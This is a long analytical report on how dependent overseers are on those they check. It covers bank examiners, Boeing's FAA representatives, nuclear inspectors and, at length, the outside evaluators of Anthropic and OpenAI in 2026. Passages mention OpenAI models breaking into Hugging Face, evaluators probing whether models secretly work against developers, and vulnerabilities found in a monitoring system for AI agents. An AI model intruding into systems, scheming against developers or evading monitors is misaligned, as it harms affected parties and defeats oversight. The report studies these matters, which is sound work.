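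A dispute over one examiner later raised doubts about how much had changed. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in late 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften this finding. They fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. She sued, and in 2014 a judge dismissed the case, ruling that the statute protecting bank whistleblowers required her to rely on a law or regulation, and that the supervisory guidance she cited was neither. The judge did not decide whether her superiors had been too soft.

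Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of them in September 2014. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Hockett (2014), a law professor who had worked alongside the bank's lawyers, told a Senate committee that the reports revealed "possible shortcomings" in carrying out recommendations like Beim's. At the same hearing, Dudley described a supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat.

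The recordings are weaker evidence than Beim's interviews. They cover one newcomer's disagreement about one bank, and a manager can reasonably overrule a new colleague who is wrong. Dudley's comparison of a bank supervisor to a fire warden may be stronger evidence, because a fire warden and a building's owner want the same thing, while a bank and its supervisor often don't.

### When state and federal examiners took turns

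Comparing strict and lenient supervisors is hard because a bank that expects trouble may choose a charter that comes with an easier supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal examiners at the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have alternated every twelve or eighteen months at many state-chartered banks. Neither the bank nor the examiners can time a turn to suit the bank's condition, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the examiners.

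The study covers 1996 to 2010 and banks whose latest rating was 1 or 2. Federal examiners were systematically tougher:

| Rating changes | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to a rating of 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The typical bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and then partly recovered after a state one. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of a bank's management, which leaves the most to judgement. The forensic experts also diverged most on the test that required judgement. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners came, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

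Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of which side was right and found that the gap was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This result is a little circular, since a problem bank is by definition one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5, although the researchers controlled for past ratings. They acknowledge that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

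The state supervisors' association sent the authors comments in March 2012 (CSBS (2012)). State regulators objected to some of the data, but one of their biggest concerns was that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, as the article *Sumit Agarwal* reports. The complaint was fair as a matter of appearance, because the study favours those two authors' employer. But the alternating visits leave much less room for sympathetic interpretation than interviews would.

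Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency. The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by about 50%, and a similar fall in house-price growth widened it by about 20%. State examiners went easier on banks when a closure would have hurt local people most. Resources also mattered, as states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard.

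The researchers found no support for the third explanation, corruption. Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency. To test whether examiners were courting future employers, the researchers collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many had moved to jobs in finance. States where more examiners had moved were stricter, which the researchers took as a sign that able examiners get better offers. But they then used the same count to measure ability and to test for a revolving door, so a larger effect of ability could mask a modest revolving-door effect.

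The result on unemployment complicates the idea of dependence, because a state examiner who fears for local jobs may share a bank's interest in staying open even if she owes the bank nothing. The plant inspector might be in the same position if half the town worked at the chemical company. No rule about the examiner's pay or contract would remove that shared interest.

### Fees and future jobs

State banking departments charge the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not charge for examining them. The OCC also relies on fees from nationally chartered banks, which provided more than 95% of its $1.1bn revenue in one fiscal year, according to *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an opinion piece in American Banker. If a bank finds the OCC too strict, it can change its charter, and the OCC then loses its fees.

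In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide similarly moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks, after the OCC started to look harder at its property appraisals. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, which the OTS also supervised, provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Accountants would treat a client of that size as a threat to their independence. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

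Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees, but the researchers didn't think this settled whether fees explain the leniency, since large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch regulators. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines the fee incentive directly and argues that banks paying higher fees may get more lenient supervision.

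Evidence on future jobs has become stronger since the CV study. American law restricts what officials may do after leaving government if their salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual number of federal employees just below the threshold, as if they had avoided a raise to keep their job options open. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) summarises the estimate that 49% of regulators in agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries respond to this incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential wage. Those who later moved to industry had started fewer enforcement actions.

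That contradicts Agarwal and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because they compared one state's examiners with another's, while the payroll study followed individuals in the agencies where outside jobs were most tempting. Hirtle and Kovner, who worked at the New York Fed, reviewed the earlier literature and judged that capture "might not play a large role", though they called the evidence mixed.

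Directors who used to work with regulators can also influence how a bank is supervised. In *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023) found that nearly one in three American banks has a director who used to regulate banks or advise a regulator, and that regulators disciplined these banks less. They think the connections bias regulators, and they doubt that regulators and banks trade favours. If they are right, banning regulators from later taking jobs at banks would address only part of the problem, because an examiner can go easy on a former colleague without wanting to work for him.

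### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, these are Boeing employees who test or review a part of the aircraft and certify, on the FAA's behalf, that it meets the rules. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they reported directly to it. Under the newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose them and its managers supervised them.

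Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's Democratic majority reported in September 2020 that a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA had raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and about the software activating repeatedly. He did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and his colleagues did not investigate them thoroughly. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

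The committee's findings fit the idea that effective oversight is the product of finding, reporting and consequences. The representative found the problem, which an outsider with less access might have missed. He reported it, but to his employer rather than the FAA. The investigation also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, so a report to the FAA might not have been enough either.

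Republicans on the committee wanted improvements but did not think the certification system was fundamentally broken, and Congress kept delegation. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each new representative chosen by a large manufacturer and to assign its own staff to advise them. It also prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work and allowed the FAA to fine those who did.

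Boeing still employs the engineers who review its aircraft on behalf of the FAA. In February 2024, an expert panel created by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these engineers. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and in the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. In January 2024, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA responded by putting more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

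The FAA has since eased its restrictions. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA had taken over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The arrangement resembles the alternating bank examinations, and should let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors.

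### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two inspectors at each operating American plant. They work there every day but report to the NRC. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them a rent-free office and access equivalent to that of its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors therefore don't depend on the plant manager's goodwill to see a pump room.

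The NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. Such a limit trades knowledge for distance. Suppose that a new inspector finds 40% of a plant's problems in her first year and that this rises by ten points a year until it reaches 80%. Suppose also that she reports 90% of what she finds at first, and eight points less each year as the staff become her friends. These numbers are invented, but they show how the trade works:

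| Year at the plant | Finds | Reports, of those found | Reports, of all problems | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 74% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 58% | 46% | 43% |
| 7 | 80% | 42% | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% | 14% | 35% |

If each successor has to learn the plant from scratch, five-year postings work best, but seven-year ones do nearly as well. Having a limit matters more than its exact length. A longer posting would make sense at a plant that is harder to learn, and Duflo and colleagues gave the same reason for longer assignments in financial auditing.

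Fees seem most dangerous when the payer can take them to another regulator. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, as the OCC does, but a reactor's owner cannot switch regulators, and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend. An individual plant therefore can't threaten the NRC's income by leaving, as Countrywide could with the OCC.

The system still failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The cavity had grown for years while NRC inspectors worked on site. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 to check for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the company's financial losses.

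### What keeps an insider independent

Boeing's representatives and the NRC's inspectors both work among the people they check and have nearly the same access as an ordinary employee. The main difference is that Boeing sets its representatives' pay and can move them, promote them or lay them off. The 2020 law gave the FAA a say in appointing the representatives, but the expert panel still worried about retaliation through pay and job security.

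An outside employer is not enough to ensure effective oversight. The state bank examiners worked for a government and were still lenient when their local economy was weak. Moving them between banks would not have fixed this, because everyone in the department would have had the same worries about local jobs. Alternating them with federal examiners, whose agency had different priorities, exposed the difference in strictness. But Agarwal and colleagues found that alternation was more lenient overall than the earlier arrangement, in which federal and state examiners were both involved every time. Rotating individuals counters familiarity but not an outlook the whole department shares. A second institution does counter that outlook, and it works better when added to every visit than when it replaces the first at half of them.

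A legal right to information reduces a reviewer's need for her host's goodwill, but only if she uses it. Federal law lets examiners of national banks question the banks' officers under oath. The examiners Beim studied also had strong powers but avoided confrontation, partly because their own managers did not reward it. Senior officials at the FAA and the NRC also gave way, despite objections from their own staff. An inspector who reports to someone outside the plant is only as independent as that person is willing to be under pressure from the plant's owner.

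## How dependent are the outside evaluators of AI companies today?

Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators of AI companies mostly work for nonprofits and private firms, and they get access because the companies invite them.

METR ran early pilot tests of new models with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, who gave it some non-public access and free computing credits. It had no formal arrangement with any of them and no commitment that access would continue, and it said publicly that these pilots were not audits.

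Outside testers have also had little control over publication. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the outside teams apply their own methods. But the company told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI also had the final say over the content of its system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models.

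### The pledges of September and the fight over them

Pressure for closer scrutiny grew after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down and argued that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

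Anthropic said that month that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

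Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter of 18 September. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Later in September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work.

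That left evaluators to negotiate with each company in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information. Reuters's sources were anonymous, so the details are uncertain, but it also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

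Companies reasonably worry about revealing trade secrets, but those secrets are hard to separate from what evaluators need to report. For example, if a new training method makes a model both more capable and more likely to deceive people, the method is a trade secret and also the main evidence of the danger.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That autumn OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations.

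OpenAI's side is available only secondhand. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's stated reason was inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether this was justified.

The three researchers say that OpenAI was backing away from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it. "Nobody had a good answer," Balesni wrote.

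OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality and may also have been narrowing what evaluators could see. Whatever its reasons, its remaining staff know that three colleagues who helped evaluators lost their jobs. Evaluators learn a lot from the staff who talk to them, and an employee who isn't sure whether she may answer a question now has more reason not to.

### What each company agreed to

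Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

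OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
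- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The table compares five arrangements at the two companies as of early December 2026. "Not public" means neither side has disclosed the term.

| Arrangement | Who selected the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who can block or redact publication | Who can end it |
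|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Anthropic reserves approval over new firms' reports | Not public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow, predefined categories | Not public |
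| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | Models, test results and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not public | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Planned for four months; rights to end it early not public |

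The last column, on removal, is the least informative, although the value of the other protections depends on how easily the company can remove the evaluator. A right to publish without a veto doesn't help an evaluator who loses access before she has finished.

### Choosing evaluators and inviting them back

Anthropic and OpenAI selected every evaluator in the table. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

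A company that chooses its evaluators could pick ones who already share its views, as governments may have done with judges. There is little sign of that so far. thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has broken its promise on access, still calls OpenAI's four partners credible. METR published criticism of Anthropic's safety claims in May, and Anthropic admitted METR's staff five months later. A company whose claims people doubt gains little from an evaluator nobody respects. But the incentive to choose respected evaluators depends on public attention, and a good reputation doesn't give an evaluator any right to be chosen.

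Renewal is a bigger problem because the terms are short. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, and Transluce has six weeks, with an intended follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. The delegates in 1787 worried about an executive who would seek reappointment from the legislature after several years, whereas Transluce will need OpenAI's agreement for its next assignment almost as soon as it finishes writing about this one.

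SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This has an innocent purpose, since a company needs to learn whether an outsider can handle information about biological weapons safely. But Anthropic will make that decision shortly after reading SecureBio's review.

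METR's record at OpenAI is mildly encouraging. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, which they outlined publicly on 22 October. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. It also provisionally agreed to another, broader test of its monitoring. So OpenAI has kept working with an evaluator after at least one critical report.

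One reason may be that the report also helped OpenAI, which says it has fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards. A company has more reason to invite back an evaluator who finds flaws it can fix than one who concludes that it should not release a model at all. No embedded evaluator has publicly reached that conclusion yet.

### What the fear of losing access does

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could withdraw at any point and could redact non-public information.

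METR earns no fees from AI companies, but it needs access to their models, data and staff to do its work. If that access counted as income and the four companies in that pilot provided equal shares, each would account for 25%, well above the accountants' benchmark of 10% or 15%. METR could not easily replace any of them, because only a handful of companies train models at this level.

METR and Redwood have been unusually open about how this dependence affects them. Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack was meant to take two days on OpenAI's premises but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They then revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters. They said the risk of deterring developers from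 inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting it.

This is the most direct evidence about dependence in AI evaluation, because the reviewers described the effect on themselves. They stood by their findings, praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed from the report. The effect may therefore have been small, but outsiders cannot compare the published report with the one the reviewers would have written if OpenAI had been obliged to give them access.

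METR and Redwood also had a better motive than DeAngelo's auditor, who keeps quiet to protect her future profits. They worried that other developers would stop inviting any evaluators, which would leave the public knowing less. An evaluator who cares only about safety can therefore have the same reason to soften a report as one who cares only about money. Raising her salary, or having a charity pay it, would not remove that reason.

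The companies also have something to lose by shutting evaluators out. After two public pledges and an accord with the White House, a company that expelled METR during an assessment would have to explain itself, especially if it was trying to sell shares. That gives some protection to an evaluator who already has access, but much less to one whose short contract expires.

### Who pays the evaluators?

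Anthropic told evaluators in October that it expects them to have expertise, financial and operational independence from the developer, enough access, and freedom to publish. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an evaluator would not qualify as independent if, for example, it held shares in the developer or received funding from it.

Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, but that fee is probably worth less to Accenture than its other Claude business. Accenture sells help with using Claude, and it has trained staff and built a business unit to do so. A damaging report on Claude could hurt those sales even if Anthropic accepted it without complaint. Faculty's evaluators may be candid, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But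 Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron gave investors reason to doubt its audits even before they learned what was wrong with the accounts.

METR avoids this conflict almost completely. METR says that it lives on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its named supporters include:

- the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED
- foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation
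- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street
- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body
- pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from many donors.

A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

METR does accept one thing of value from the companies, a large supply of free tokens (the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models). It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Adan and colleagues would count such tokens as only partly METR's own.

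Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the evaluator METR's real dependence on the company comes through METR's donors. In a post of 14 September, Bass (2026) argued that the Good Ventures foundation holds more than $7bn of Anthropic stock, which came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that the foundation funds most of the organisations around METR. In his view, "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and can't risk harming the company.

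The last claim is wrong if METR's account of its funding is right. METR also doesn't name Good Ventures among its donors, although its list ends with "many others" and a pooled fund can include money from unnamed donors. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares would have some interest in Anthropic's success. But it would take several steps for that interest to affect how a METR researcher words a finding, and Bass did not show that anyone had taken them.

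Bass also argued that the same money promotes fear of AI, and that this alarm creates hype for the models. His theory is difficult to test because it would fit both a mild METR report on the risks at Anthropic, which could protect the shares, and a harsh one, which could promote fear.

He also wrote that staff at these organisations belong to one community and move between them, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. Many people who evaluate AI models do share a set of concerns with people who build them, which is partly why they were willing to learn the subject. METR's rule on donations can't prevent this. Accountants would call it a familiarity threat. An evaluator could accept an explanation from a friend at Anthropic that she would question from a stranger, though the friend may also tell her more.

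### Future work

The evidence on future jobs is thinner than for any other channel of dependence. The clearest case involves a whole organisation. According to thezvi, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than the price. But the main readers of Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than oversight.

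To protect trade secrets, the companies discussed with evaluators whether to prevent those embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could make evaluators more dependent, because each would have only one client at a time. It would also make it harder for anyone to compare two companies' practices at first hand. METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, so the organisation could work with both, even if individual staff members might not be able to.

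### How much evaluators can see

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The first two exclusions would matter in few investigations of a model's behaviour, but the third could matter more, for instance if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to follow.

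OpenAI's evaluators see less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

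Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones.

Critics say that this is not what Altman promised. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' tasks are very narrow and that outsiders rely on employees to tell them what they are missing. thezvi adds that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is smaller than the broad survey METR had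 proposed in October.

OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and can use a set process to get a company statement about things they have learned informally. OpenAI also says that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the signatories did not define independent evaluation. But the accord is the weaker of the two promises OpenAI made in September.

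The two sides seem to disagree about what evaluators are for. If Apollo's job is to answer four agreed questions about whether models subvert their developers, it needs the records that bear on those questions, many of which OpenAI has offered. It doesn't obviously need to read what engineers say about a product launch. But if its job is to notice problems that nobody at OpenAI has thought to ask about, or that people there would prefer not to discuss, a list of approved people and documents would keep it from doing much of that job. Such a list would leave out information like the Boeing representative's concerns and the plant's night-shift gossip.

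The critics have the better argument in this dispute, because "employee-like access" suggests the second job, and an employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. thezvi makes the same complaint but also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to sign these agreements and that they will produce useful work. A narrow investigation by a good evaluator can still find something important.

Lack of time also limits access. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material to read in so few days that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much less reliable than their own. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of the company's answers were given in good faith. It did not think its methods would withstand a developer trying to mislead it.

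Government evaluators also depend on companies for access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute needs no fee from developers, but it gets early access to American models only if the companies provide it. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving it that access until 11 October 2026.

### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators gained more control over publication during 2026 than over anything else, but the terms still vary between assessments. For the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

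METR had better terms for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR's embedded staff have better terms still. Anthropic can make them remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

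A company with the right to redact an evaluator's report can remove much of the evidence, even when it redacts openly. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

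Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

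His second reason is serious, since it would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. But outsiders can't check it, because only METR and Anthropic know whether the redacted passages would help a competitor. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing about its research could give the same reason.

A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), against relying on this kind of trust. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. An accountant's one-line opinion is useful because it refers to rules that other accountants know. AI evaluators don't have such rules yet, so readers need to see the evidence to know what an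 evaluator's opinion means.

METR's staff did not fully agree about how much Anthropic had accelerated, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Outsiders cannot see the evidence and judge for themselves who was right, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. METR's appearance of independence, which Bass attacked, therefore matters more than it would if the data were public.

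### A published disagreement

On the same day as that assessment, METR published a criticism of its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) responded to a section of the company's August report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

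METR could say this because it had read a private version of the report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

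A reviewer needed more than the public report to find this, and needed the right to publish to disclose it. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026).

These disagreements count against the idea that METR goes easy on Anthropic to keep its access. But they are a fairly mild test, because METR accepted in November that the risk from these models was low, and the dispute was over how close the models had come to a warning line. Anthropic lost some credibility over the wording of a report, but it did not have to withdraw a product or delay a release. METR has not yet had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wants to sell is too dangerous to use.

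## Where do an AI company's incentives differ from a legislature's?

METR criticised Anthropic's safety claims in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave METR's staff company computers and office space. Madison's argument does not predict this. He expected a legislature to prefer an executive who would sign its bills and saw no reason for it to reappoint one who kept rejecting them. But an AI company has customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere, and it may need them to believe that somebody has checked its work.

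### When a company gains from a strict reviewer

Suppose that 80% of new AI models are safe, and that a strict reviewer passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of every hundred models, 76 are safe and pass, and 2 are unsafe and pass. So:

chance that a model is safe, given a pass = 76 / (76 + 2) = 97%

A dependent reviewer also passes 95% of the safe models, but she passes 70% of the unsafe ones because she wants to keep her clients. Now 14 unsafe models pass:

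chance that a model is safe, given a pass = 76 / (76 + 14) = 84%

Her approval adds only four points to the 80% that people would have believed without any review. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company with a good model might want the strict reviewer. The company also has to consider what happens if its model fails, which lowers public confidence to 18% if the reviewer is strict and to 40% if she is dependent. Counting both outcomes, average public confidence changes like this:

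| | Strict reviewer | Dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 80% | 80% |
| After reviewing a safe model | 93% | 82% |
| After reviewing an unsafe model | 26% | 71% |

A company that knows its model is safe gains 13 points from the strict reviewer and only 2 from the dependent one. A company that knows its model is unsafe loses 54 points with the strict reviewer and 9 with the dependent one, so it will look for a lenient reviewer or avoid review. A company that knows no more than the public gains nothing on average from either, because the risk of failing cancels the benefit of passing. A company's desire for a credible verdict therefore protects reviewers mainly when the company expects to pass.

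The audience also has to know which reviewers are strict. If half are strict, half are dependent, and nobody can tell which, a pass from any of them raises confidence to about 90%. Clients of strict reviewers then get less credit than they have earned, clients of dependent reviewers get more, and even a company with a safe model has no reason to choose a strict reviewer.

### Audits that no law required

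Companies bought outside reviews before anyone forced them to. In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) used examples going back to eleventh-century English merchant guilds to argue that regulation did not create auditing. Investors who can't see what managers do with their money will pay less for a company's shares, so managers who can show that they are honest raise money more cheaply.

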